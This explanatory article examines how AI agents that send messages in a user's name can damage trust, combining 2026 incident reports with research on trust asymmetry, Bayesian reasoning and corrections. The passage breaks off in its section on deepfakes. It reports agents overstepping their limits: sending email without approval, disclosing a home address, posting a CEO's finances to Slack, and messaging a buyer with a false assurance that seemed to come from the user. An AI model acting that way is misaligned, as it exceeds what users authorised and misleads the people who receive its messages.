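# Damage to trust when an AI agent acts in a user's name toward others

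## What goes wrong when an AI agent sends messages as its user?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a message or booking a table. In 2026 many people connected agents to their email, text-message and workplace accounts. An agent connected this way acts in the user's name. Its messages come from the user's account or carry the user's signature, so recipients assume the user sent them. Some of these messages are rude, wrong or sent to the wrong person, and others seem personal although the user didn't write them. People who receive such messages may trust the user less.

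The user is the person or business the agent acts for, and the recipient is the colleague, friend, customer or stranger who gets the message. Most of the trouble starts because neither of them sees the whole exchange. The user knows what they asked for but often not what the agent sent. The recipient sees only the message and usually has no sign that an agent was involved.

### Drafting and sending

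People have used AI to write emails for years, and a drafted email can be as tactless as one that an agent sends. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, explains that a chatbot drafts an email, whereas an agent can look up the relevant information, write the email and send it. Someone who uses a drafting tool reads the text, perhaps changes it, and then vouches for it by sending it. When an agent sends the message, the recipient may be the first person to read it.

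An AI agent may message a third person without showing the user. The same kind of language model that powers a chatbot runs in a loop, as the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) explains, so the agent can keep working while the user is doing something else. A Wall Street Journal report on personal agents, carried by Mint, adds that an agent breaks a request into a series of steps and often does not show them to the user.

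An agent can damage its user's trust by sending a message without approval, even when the message is harmless. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was testing Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, when it sent an email from her account without checking with her. In a post quoted in Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, Stanton called the email "innocuous", but she still told the agent that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) argues that she was right to treat sending as different from reading or drafting, because the recipient has already seen a sent email under the user's name, and the only remedy is a second, awkward message from the user.

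Stanton's post is the only evidence for this case, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* uses the word "reportedly" in describing it. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an automated summary, refers to several emails, although Stanton described only one. It classifies the Instinct complaints as a hazard rather than an incident because no actual harm is on record. Stanton was describing her own trust in the agent. How the recipient took the email, and whether it affected their trust in her, is unknown.

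An agent can have permissions that fall between drafting messages and sending them unsupervised. When Meta launched its agent Muse, it let users choose whether Muse could only read their email or also send it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes finer settings that let a user limit a permission to one task, one service or a period of time. Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions but proceed with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

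Even a request for approval does not guarantee that the user has seen the message. In January 2026, a user of Google's Gemini said that it had sent a text at dawn to a colleague the user did not know well, during the user's conversation with it about an imaginary smuggling trip to China. The Korea Herald's *AI sent message without consent?* reports Google's response that the user may have replied "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send the message. If Google is right, the user approved the message without realising it.

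### How common such agents have become

At the start of 2026, running an AI agent was mostly a pastime for programmers. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, had appeared the previous November, and its creator, Peter Steinberger, described it as a project for technically skilled people who understood the risks. By the autumn, large companies were offering agents to everyone. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, with a free tier, and downloads rose steeply. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's AI business, had 418,000 weekly users on 14 September, up 24% in a week, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026). OpenAI released always-on assistants called dots, which users can connect to Slack and Microsoft Teams. Instinct raised $1 billion on 28 September at a valuation of $10 billion. The company has not said how many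 users it has, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*.

These figures don't include the number of messages sent, and it is not clear what share of users let their agents send messages without asking. But these products are meant to send messages, among other things, and many of those messages are mundane. Shalini Dinesh, a mother in Austin, had Muse organise her son's thirteenth birthday party, and it texted every invited child's parents with a release form for the paintball venue and advice on clothing. Those parents had not signed up for an AI agent, but they got messages from one because Dinesh had. When Muse appeared, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that systems of this kind could act in ways that "damage someone's reputation" with very little input from the user.

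### What a recipient's trust consists of

The user stands to lose other people's trust, which is a more precise term here than reputation. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and much of the later research on trust at work builds on this definition. A manager who lets a colleague write to an important client without asking to see the email first trusts the colleague in this sense, because the manager will suffer if the colleague blunders.

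People are willing to take that risk partly by temperament, since some trust more readily than others, and partly because of what they believe about the other person. Mayer and colleagues sort those beliefs into three grounds:

- **Ability**: the person is competent in the matter at hand.
- **Benevolence**: the person wants to do good to the one who trusts.
- **Integrity**: the person keeps to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable.

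Under these definitions, ability belongs to a particular domain, so a garbled invoice should reduce trust in an architect's bookkeeping but not in their architectural work. Benevolence is specific to a relationship, so an insulting email to one colleague need not change what another colleague, who is on good terms with the user, expects. Integrity depends on the principles of the person who trusts, so two recipients can learn that an AI wrote their birthday greeting and only one of them feel deceived.

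Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is how able, well-meaning and principled a person is. An agent's message can damage trust without any change in the user's trustworthiness. For example, a recipient reads a careless email and concludes that the user is careless, though the user neither wrote nor saw it. But the user did decide to let an agent send messages unread, and a recipient who finds that out may reasonably treat the decision as evidence about the user, so the loss of trust is not entirely a misunderstanding.

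### Four kinds of failure

An AI agent's messages can cause trouble in four ways: they can be rude, contain mistakes, go to the wrong people, or pass for the user's personal words. A single message can do several of these at once, but the distinctions are useful because each problem puts a different basis for trust at risk.

**Rude messages** mainly threaten the recipient's trust in the user's benevolence. Someone who gets a brusque or accusing note is likely to conclude that the user does not much care how they feel. If the accusation is also unfair, they may doubt the user's integrity too. An agent could produce such a note when a user types "chase him about the report", which gives the purpose of the message but not its tone. Yet rudeness hardly features in the incidents that reached the press in 2026. The users who went public complained about money, privacy and messages they had not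 authorised. Perhaps agents are seldom rude, or a curt email makes a poor news story. The user may also never hear about the rudeness, since a colleague who feels slighted may say nothing.

**Mistaken messages** get a fact, a date or a price wrong, and they first threaten trust in ability. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. Muse apparently suggested to one buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for an item. Meta acknowledged the error when the Associated Press asked about it, which makes this one of the better-documented failures. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had Instinct arrange her dinners on a trip to New York, and it booked a table for an evening when it had a record of her other plans. Benning then had it ask the restaurant to cancel the booking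 and waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, and the restaurant agreed.

Both mistakes look like little more than incompetence to someone who knows what happened, but they can look worse to the recipient. A buyer who hears one price and then a higher one may suspect the seller of playing games, and a restaurant may suspect a diner of booking three tables to choose between on the night, because some diners do. The recipient has to guess whether the error was honest, and that guess determines whether they lose trust in the user's ability or integrity. Benning estimates that Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time. That is one user's impression and covers shopping and taxis as well as messages, but an agent with that record and ten errands a day would get about one wrong each day.

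An AI agent can send **messages to the wrong people**. Shane Mac, chief executive of the startup XMTP Labs, ran two Grok Bot agents. One, named "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts, and the other had access to the company's internal Slack. In early October 2026 an employee alerted him to a Slack post that showed the balances of his current and savings accounts, the costs of a house he was having built, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that the post appeared under Mac's name and that other executives could see it for about two hours.

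Mac described the post publicly and again to the Wall Street Journal, so there is no doubt that it went up, but accounts of the cause differ. The Journal reported that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac's follow-up post said that it had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. Heute, drawing on the German technology site t3n, reported that the two agents had communicated with each other and quoted Mac as saying that nobody had asked for the post. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. These explanations could all be partly true. It would make some difference to Mac's colleagues whether their boss gave a sloppy instruction or the software acted without one.

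The information Mac's agents posted was his own, so he betrayed nobody's confidence. Colleagues who saw it could mainly question his care, which is a matter of ability, and perhaps wonder what company information the agents might post next. If the figures had been an employee's salary and debts, the employee would also have had reason to question Mac's integrity.

A case from July 2026 is milder and probably more typical. ChatGPT was supposed to ask three lawyers separately for quotes, but it put all three in one thread. Each lawyer could then see who the competitors were, and any who replied to all would reveal their price to the others. Asking several lawyers for quotes is fine, but doing it this way makes the client look clumsy at best, and at worst indifferent to the lawyers' position, before they have started working together.

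An agent can also send far too many messages. At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By Boyd's account, the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts apparently at random. Bloomberg broke the story, which appears as Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) and at full length as The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Neither version includes how many contacts got messages, what the messages said or what those people thought of Boyd afterwards. Steinberger replied that OpenClaw was unfinished and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines.

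A flood like that may damage trust less than its size suggests, because five hundred texts in a row look like a malfunction. Something similar happened to a writer at Boxmining who had moved an OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp to another service. Overnight, the agent kept trying to restore the old connection and answered every WhatsApp message from the writer's girlfriend with an automated pairing request. She woke up to a string of strange messages that clearly came from a machine.

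**Messages that pass for the user's personal words** lack that safeguard. The other three kinds can pass for the user's words too, but with this kind that is the fault, even if the message is polite, correct and properly addressed. The clearest example is Robb's keyboard sale in late September 2026. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address for the pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, the message "Yep, I'm here!" went out from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about the deal or the messages. He told the Associated Press that it was almost as if the agent had been teasing the man.

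The three words would have been friendly if Robb had typed them at his front door. Instead, a stranger stood outside a house in the dark with a false written assurance that appeared to come from the owner. This directly threatens trust in Robb's integrity, because as far as the buyer could tell, Robb had lied to him. Robb later worked out that the agent had taken his address from his Marketplace profile and shared it under an "always allow" permission. He had granted that permission himself, but assumed the agent would still check with him first. He and the buyer eventually made amends.

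A message written by an agent can pass for the user's own words even if nothing in it is false. When a friend writes to say how sorry she is about a death in the family, the reader values the note partly because she wrote it herself. If an agent wrote and sent it, the reader's trust in her benevolence and integrity is at risk, but only if the reader finds out. Until then, the note has its intended effect. A rude or mistaken message starts to damage trust when the recipient reads it, but here the damage may not appear for years, if at all. Stanton's "innocuous" email may be an example.

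### Ana and Ben

Nearly all of this evidence comes from users. Boyd, Mac, Stanton and Robb each described what their agents had done, and users with odder stories and larger followings probably got more attention. Boyd's contacts, Mac's executives and the man outside Robb's house did not give their side. The cases show that agents send such messages but provide very little evidence of how much trust anyone lost. That evidence has to come mostly from experiments, in which researchers can keep a message the same and change one thing about it. An invented example can isolate a single change in the same way.

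Ana lets an AI agent send messages from her work account. Her team misses a deadline because a client handed over its material late. Ana asks the agent to follow up on the project and goes into a meeting. The project plan lists her colleague Ben's name next to the deadline, and the agent sends him a message signed as Ana: "You missed the deadline. I need you to take this more seriously."

The message reaches Ben, its intended recipient, but it is rude and wrongly blames him for a delay that he knows was the client's fault. He assumes Ana wrote it. He can't tell whether she failed to check the facts, doesn't mind how she speaks to him, or is looking for someone to blame, and each would count against her for a different reason. It doesn't occur to him that she hasn't read the message. He does have two years of courteous emails from her to weigh against it.

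## Why can one bad message cost more trust than many good ones earn?

Ben has received two years of courteous emails from Ana and one rude one. Most people would expect the rude one to matter a good deal, even though the courteous ones far outnumber it. A well-known idea in psychology supports them. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) put forward the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. It is typically "created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant".

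### Slovic's evidence and its critics

Paul Slovic, who studies how people judge risks, and his colleagues showed people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. One statement described good record-keeping, for example, and another poor record-keeping. Slovic originally reported only the share of people who picked the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, went back to the full data and found that bad news also had the larger effect on average. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records did the most damage, and a failure to give to local charities did the least.

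Slovic's explanation was that people pay more attention to bad news and give it more weight. He also noted that bad events tend to be definite, like an accident or a lie, whereas good conduct is mostly uneventful. For example, it is hard to count the good events in a day when a nuclear plant runs safely. Similarly, Ben could probably quote Ana's rude email from memory but would struggle to recall any particular polite one.

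Distrust can also sustain itself. Slovic noted that people interpret new events according to how much they already trust. Eiser and White add that distrustful people tend to avoid others, so they have fewer chances to find out they were wrong.

Many people already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about a plant may have had more effect either because it was bad or because they expected it. To separate these explanations, White and Eiser wrote six good events and six bad ones and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry.

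In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, but people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still counted for more only among people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust also made a difference.

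Eiser surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Their opinions had moved against nuclear power, but only modestly, and their earlier views still predicted their later ones well. The survey measured attitudes rather than trust, but it suggests that even a failure as serious as Chernobyl doesn't necessarily erase people's good opinion.

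The asymmetry also depends on whether people are judging a single event or a general policy. White and Eiser compared the two for a nuclear plant. On a scale from −3 to +3, a bad event lowered trust by 1.55 points and a good event raised it by only 0.83. For policies the figures were 1.68 and 1.69, so the asymmetry disappeared. When they sorted Slovic's original statements in the same way, the gap was again much wider for events than for policies.

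The asymmetry is strongest for single events, and an email is one. A habit of reading every message before it goes out is more like a policy. If the finding about plant managers also holds for colleagues, Ana could gain about as much trust from that habit as she would lose by letting an agent send messages she hasn't read.

Some mistakes don't lower trust. In another of White and Eiser's studies, trust in managers rose after they shut down a plant and warned local residents, even though the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. Missing a real danger did lower trust, but far less when the managers admitted the mistake than when they kept quiet about it.

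All these participants were rating institutions, mostly from hypothetical news, and Eiser and White distinguish that kind of trust from trust in friends and family. The studies show that the asymmetry exists under some conditions, but they don't explain why an email should change what Ben thinks of Ana.

### What a bad act reveals about a person

In 1987, the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston offered the explanation that people judge character by sorting others into categories, such as honest and dishonest, and that some behaviour is much more useful for sorting than other behaviour. A behaviour's diagnosticity is how strongly it distinguishes one kind of person from another.

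To measure this, they asked participants how likely an honest person would be to steal money from a roommate's wallet, and how likely a dishonest person would be to do so, each on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure to test whether an AI label makes a message less diagnostic. In its example, if someone answers 1 for the honest person and 6 for the dishonest one, the theft scores 6 ÷ (1 + 6), or 0.86, as a sign of dishonesty. A score of 0.5 would mean that the act was no help in telling them apart.

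Bad acts usually reveal more about a person's morality than good ones do. Honest people very rarely steal from their roommates, so a theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. Seeing someone return a library book reveals almost nothing about their honesty, because dishonest people also routinely return library books and pay for their groceries.

When judging ability, though, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. A strong chess player sometimes blunders, but a weak one almost never beats a grandmaster, so one brilliant game is better evidence of skill than one blunder is of incompetence.

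This suggests that a rude message should do more damage than a factual slip such as a wrong date. Rudeness affects how warm a person seems, meaning how kind, friendly and well-meaning, and considerate people are expected not to send rude messages. A wrong date reflects on ability, but even competent people get dates wrong. Ana could also make up for a wrong date with one impressive piece of work, whereas no single polite email would make up for an insult. The factual slip does less damage only if the recipient believes it was an honest mistake.

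The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the neat theory suggests. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, tried to reproduce the asymmetries in conditions closer to ordinary life. Students imagined moving to a new area and learned about eight neighbours, one behaviour at a time. After ten behaviours per neighbour, ratings of the mostly warm neighbours had risen by 19 points on a 100-point scale and ratings of the mostly cold ones had fallen by 22. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. A second study found no asymmetry for competence, and a third found none for either warmth or competence.

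One likely reason is that the behaviour was mild. A typical "fairly cold" neighbour arrived late for a meeting and falsely blamed the bus. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017) argues that people expect even a moral person to lapse in moderate ways, so a moderate lapse should be weak evidence of bad character. The agent's message to Ben is worse than a fib about a bus, because the agent unfairly accuses him and then lectures him, but it is much less serious than theft. A curt "Any update?" would probably score close to 0.5.

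### Ben's arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much one message should matter. Suppose Ben is 90% sure that Ana is considerate. He thinks a considerate person would send a message like this one 5% of the time in the same situation, and an inconsiderate person 50% of the time.

Imagine 100 colleagues about whom Ben knows what he knew about Ana. Ninety are considerate, and 4.5 of those send the message. Ten are inconsiderate, and 5 of those send it. That makes 9.5 senders, of whom 4.5 are considerate:

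(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.045 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 47%

One message has taken Ben from near certainty to slightly worse than a coin toss.

Ana's next messages are polite. In this example, a considerate person is polite 95% of the time and an inconsiderate person 50%. Ben's confidence that Ana is considerate rises to 63% after the first polite message, 76% after the second, 86% after the third and 92% after the fourth, so it takes four polite messages to undo one rude one.

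Ben started with odds of 9 to 1 that Ana was considerate. The rude message is ten times as likely to come from an inconsiderate person, so it divides those odds by ten. A polite message is only 1.9 times as likely to come from a considerate person, so it multiplies them by 1.9. It takes four polite messages to undo the rude one, because three multiply the odds by only about 7, while four multiply them by about 13.

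Ben isn't being unfair or oversensitive, because he applies the same rule to good and bad messages. The asymmetry arises because inconsiderate people are polite half the time and because he already thinks well of Ana. He expects her to be courteous, so he learns little when she is. Before he opens her email, he thinks there is a 90.5% chance that it will be polite, which would raise his confidence by about 4.5 points, and a 9.5% chance that it will be rude, which would lower it by about 43. Weighted by their chances, the gain and the loss cancel exactly.

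These percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If considerate people sent such messages 20% of the time, Ben's confidence would fall only to 78%, and two polite messages would restore it. The same figures could apply to a factual mistake. If Ben were 90% sure that Ana was competent, and competent people got a date wrong 20% of the time and incompetent people 50%, one wrong date from Ana would again lower his confidence to 78%. But if she then did a piece of work that 20% of competent people and only 2% of incompetent people could do, his confidence would rise to 97%.

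Recovery could also take many more than four messages. After a quarrel, even an inconsiderate colleague may be on best behaviour for a while. If Ben thinks such a person would now be polite 80% of the time, each polite message is only weak evidence that his colleague is considerate, and he needs 14 of them to get back to 90%.

In White and Eiser's study, people who thought well of a drug company were affected less by bad news about it than by good news, although the model implies that bad news should shake their opinion. The model leaves out the possibility that people who trust someone may question the bad news itself. Eiser and White cite an observation from the 1950s that people sometimes deny that a trusted source was responsible for the message. Such denial used to be mostly wishful thinking, but it would be correct if an AI agent wrote the email.

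Real people may also overreact. Li, Daunizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating*, sent participants a few facts a day about a fictional employee and a holiday house, and compared their ratings with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In the first study, which followed 86 people for six days, facts that contradicted an impression changed people's ratings more than they would have changed the ideal reasoner's, especially when the facts were bad. The researchers had predicted that people would cling to their first impressions.

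Some of that apparent bias may be reasonable. The ideal reasoner in the study gave good and bad facts equal weight, but Ben has reason to give a rude act more weight than a polite one. The effect was the same whether people were rating the employee or the house, which suggests that it has little to do with judging character specifically.

### Bad behaviour with and without a lie

Ben's calculation assumes that polite messages keep arriving and that he takes them at face value. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested what happens when a person has reason to doubt the messages they receive.

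In one experiment, 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a trust game for seven rounds. In each round the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was fictional, and the researchers used the same script for every player. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in each of the other five.

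Before each of the two bad rounds, half the players also received a handwritten note in which their partner falsely said that they would return $12. Before the third round, some players received a promise of $9 every round from then on, some an apology, some both and some neither.

When the partner had not lied, good behaviour was enough to restore trust. Players started passing money again as they saw the partner play fairly, and those who had received no promise eventually trusted the partner as much as those who had. The promise sped up the recovery, raising the share of players who passed in round three by 58 percentage points, but its effect had nearly gone by round six.

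The lies affected the recovery of trust more than its initial fall. Among players who received neither a promise nor an apology, those with a lying partner were just as likely to pass in round three as those with a merely selfish one, perhaps because trust had little further to fall. But the players who had received lies were 30 percentage points less likely to pass by round five and 36 points less likely by round six. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated the long-run gap at 37 points. A promise also had a much smaller immediate benefit when it came from someone who had already broken two. The apology had no significant effect with or without lies, but it offered no explanation or amends.

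A lie makes bad behavior harder to explain innocently. Someone who returns nothing might be confused about the game or trying it out, but someone who promises $12 first and then returns nothing probably meant to cheat. After that, fair play is weaker evidence of good character, because a cheat would also play fair for a while to win back a victim. This is a more severe version of the problem with Ana's politeness after a quarrel.

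Seven rounds are too few to show that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, as Schweitzer and colleagues concluded. Their long-run figure comes from extending a fitted curve. But the experiment also made recovery too easy, because players saw their partner's good behaviour even when they kept their money and took no risk. A colleague who stops replying to Ana sees no more of her emails, and so misses any good behaviour that might restore trust.

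Ana's message to Ben was unfair, but he has no particular reason to think she knew it was false. A false assurance is more dangerous. The buyer who read "Yep, I'm here!" outside Matt Robb's house was in much the same position as the players who received a note promising $12.

### New contacts and old friends

In that trust game the partner behaved badly from the start, before any goodwill had built up. *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) varied the timing of the bad behavior. Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. A programmed partner betrayed them in two consecutive rounds, either at the start, after five rounds or after ten, and then cooperated 30 times in a row. A comparison group was never betrayed. With ten rounds left, the researchers announced when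 the game would end, which made cooperation riskier because there was less time to punish a cheat.

The first experiment had 138 participants. In the last ten rounds, those whose partner had betrayed them at the start cooperated 69% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had ten good rounds first. In a second experiment with 108 participants, the rates were 61% and 86%. Thirty cooperative moves did not make up for two bad ones at the beginning. The bad start seems to have reduced cooperation by lowering players' opinion of the partner rather than by making them angry, since their anger faded.

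On the final move, when nobody could retaliate, players who had been betrayed at any point, whether early or later, cooperated less than those who had not. The effect was small and appeared only when Lount and colleagues pooled the two experiments. They suggest that players may have cooperated earlier because they stood to gain from it rather than because they trusted each other. If so, a colleague might keep working smoothly with Ana after a bad message but still hesitate to rely on her when it mattered.

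*Can I Still Trust You?* (2024) found the opposite about timing. Late violations did more harm than early ones when 208 Americans played 20 rounds of a trust game. *When Trust Backfires* (Vogt, Watabe and Komiya, 2014) may explain part of the conflict. It found that people who begin with little trust tolerate early betrayals better than late ones, because they expect a stranger to be cautious at first. People who begin with high trust show the reverse pattern. Lount and colleagues had their students read about the benefits of cooperation before playing, so those students probably began with high trust. It isn't clear whether this also explains the 2024 result.

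Timing alone, then, doesn't settle whether a new contact or an old friend will take a bad message harder. Much depends on what the recipient expected, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the stakes. With the percentages from Ben's case, the same rude message has these effects:

| Recipient | Confidence that the user is considerate | After one rude message | After four polite ones |
|---|---|---|---|
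| New contact | 50% | 9% | 57% |
| Colleague such as Ben | 90% | 47% | 92% |
| Old friend | 99% | 91% | 99% |

It takes four polite messages to repair the damage in every row, but the old friend still thinks well of the user in the meantime and will go on reading them. The new contact has almost given up on the user and may never see four more. Many of the people an agent writes to are strangers, such as a buyer on Facebook Marketplace or a lawyer asked for a quote, and they can deal with someone else. Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding about people without firm views also suggests that bad news most affects those who haven't made up their minds.

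A long relationship doesn't always protect trust. *How Can I Trust You Again?* (2026), a survey about romantic betrayal, found that trust fell steeply when people discovered the betrayal and had only partly recovered by the time they answered. In *Investigating multidimensional organisational trust through breach* (2023), employees with a strong relationship to their leader were more likely to regain trust after a breach, but much less so if the leader had lied to them, betrayed a confidence or belittled them in public. Ana's agent sent its rebuke only to Ben. If it had posted the same two sentences in the team's Slack channel, the two years of courteous emails might have counted for much less.

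## Does a correction undo the impression a message has made?

After her meeting, Ana sees what her agent sent and writes to Ben: "I didn't write that. My AI agent sent it before I'd seen it." The message had cut Ben's confidence that she is considerate from 90% to 47%. If he believes her, the message is no longer evidence of how she speaks to people, and his confidence should return to about 90%. He may still mind, separately, that she let an agent write to him unsupervised.

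People don't always revise their opinions so neatly. Even if Ben did, the message might have affected more than his opinion of Ana.

### What stays behind

A message can leave the recipient with an impression of the user, information, and the results of anything they did in response. A correction mainly affects the impression.

Information tends to keep its effect after a correction because its value doesn't depend on who sent it. The three lawyers whom ChatGPT put in one thread still know who their rivals are and that the client is shopping around, even if they accept that the client never meant to tell them. Matt Robb can explain that his agent should not have suggested a price $100 below his minimum, but the buyer now has a lower figure in mind and may hold out for it.

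The recipient may also have acted before the correction arrives. The man who read "Yep, I'm here!" was already outside Robb's house. Ben might have complained to his manager, or spent the evening collecting emails to prove the client was late. Ana's explanation would come too late to save him that work, and the manager may never hear it. If Ben sent an angry reply, he now has something to apologise for too.

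Ana can deal with some of this by practical means, such as speaking to the manager herself. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether a correction can also remove the impression a message has made. Their older experiments did not involve AI agents, and each resembles Ben's situation only partly.

### Words the writer didn't choose

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some read a defence of Castro and others a criticism. According to the exam question printed above the essay, the writer had either been free to choose a side or been told which side to take. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

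When the writer had a free choice, readers put the writer of the defence at 59.6 and the writer of the criticism at 17.4, a gap of 42 points. When readers knew that the instructor had picked the side, the scores were 44.1 and 22.9, a gap of 21 points, so this knowledge removed only about half of the essay's effect. An assigned essay is poor evidence of what its writer thinks, and readers who ignored it would have given both writers about the same score.

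In case some students hadn't noticed the instruction, Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students. This time the essay was a draft speech for a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe. The gap fell from 35 points to 18, again by about half. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech knew the debater had little freedom, which they rated at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having some readers first write an assigned speech themselves made no consistent difference. A third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation, produced the same pattern even though the listeners heard the speaker receive a ready-made list of arguments.

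Ben should find it easier than these readers to set the words aside, because Ana didn't write the message. The student did write the essay, and Jones and Harris suspected that readers took its arguments as a sign of some real conviction. But the readers knew about the assignment before they started, whereas Ben first took the message as Ana's and has to change his mind. Because of these differences, the figure of one half doesn't apply to him. He could still, like the readers, hold someone partly to a position he knows she didn't choose.

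The averages also don't show how much readers disagreed. Estimates varied far more for the assigned defence of Castro than for any other essay in the first experiment, because some readers largely discounted it and others hardly did. Two colleagues who get the same explanation from Ana could likewise form quite different views of her.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Like Ben, the participants in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) received the evidence before the correction. In the study, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them that they had done well or badly, then revealed that the scores had been chosen at random in advance. Participants understood this, but their opinions of their own ability still leaned towards the false score.

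The second experiment also had observers, who watched a participant get the false score and overheard the researchers withdraw it. Their opinions of the participant persisted too. Ben's position is closest to theirs, since he is also judging someone else.

One likely reason is that people look for explanations of what they have learned, and they still believe those explanations after the original evidence is discredited. After reading the rude message, Ben might remember that Ana left him out of a meeting in March and decide that she has never respected him. Her correction addresses only the message, and it doesn't occur to him to reconsider why she left him out of the meeting. Ross and colleagues found that most of the false self-perceptions disappeared when they also explained to participants how beliefs can persist in this way. It is less clear whether this would work as well for opinions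 of another person.

Later researchers studied the same problem with news-like stories. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and then read a retraction. When asked later why the fire spread so fast, many still mention the materials. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information. The remaining effect was small and only just statistically significant. It was a correlation of −0.05 (about a tenth of a standard deviation), where zero would mean that no effect remained.

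Averages like this are still in dispute. In December 2025, Chan and Albarracin defended their own meta-analysis on science misinformation against the critique named in the title of their paper, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025).

Opinions of people may be easier to correct than beliefs about events. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 Americans each. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them dull. One damning statement said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. Some participants later read a plain statement that he had not done it.

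After retraction, the claims about the affair and the tree had no detectable effect on John's likability, but about a fifth of the damage from the claim about the dog remained. Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments and got an inconclusive result. They suggest that the true effect may be very small.

This is encouraging for Ana, because a bare denial repaired most of the damage. But the participants had known John for only a few minutes, and he hadn't accused them of anything. Mickelberg and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a corrected claim kept influencing people because it fitted what they already believed. For example, a false story that a politician had taken a felon's money continued to hurt the politician only among supporters of the opposing party. If Ben already half suspected that Ana blames others when things go wrong, her denial might do less good.

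### Knowing that an AI made it

The closest evidence involving AI comes from deepfakes, AI-made videos that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting he took a bribe. They warned viewers beforehand that the video was a deepfake. A comparison group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

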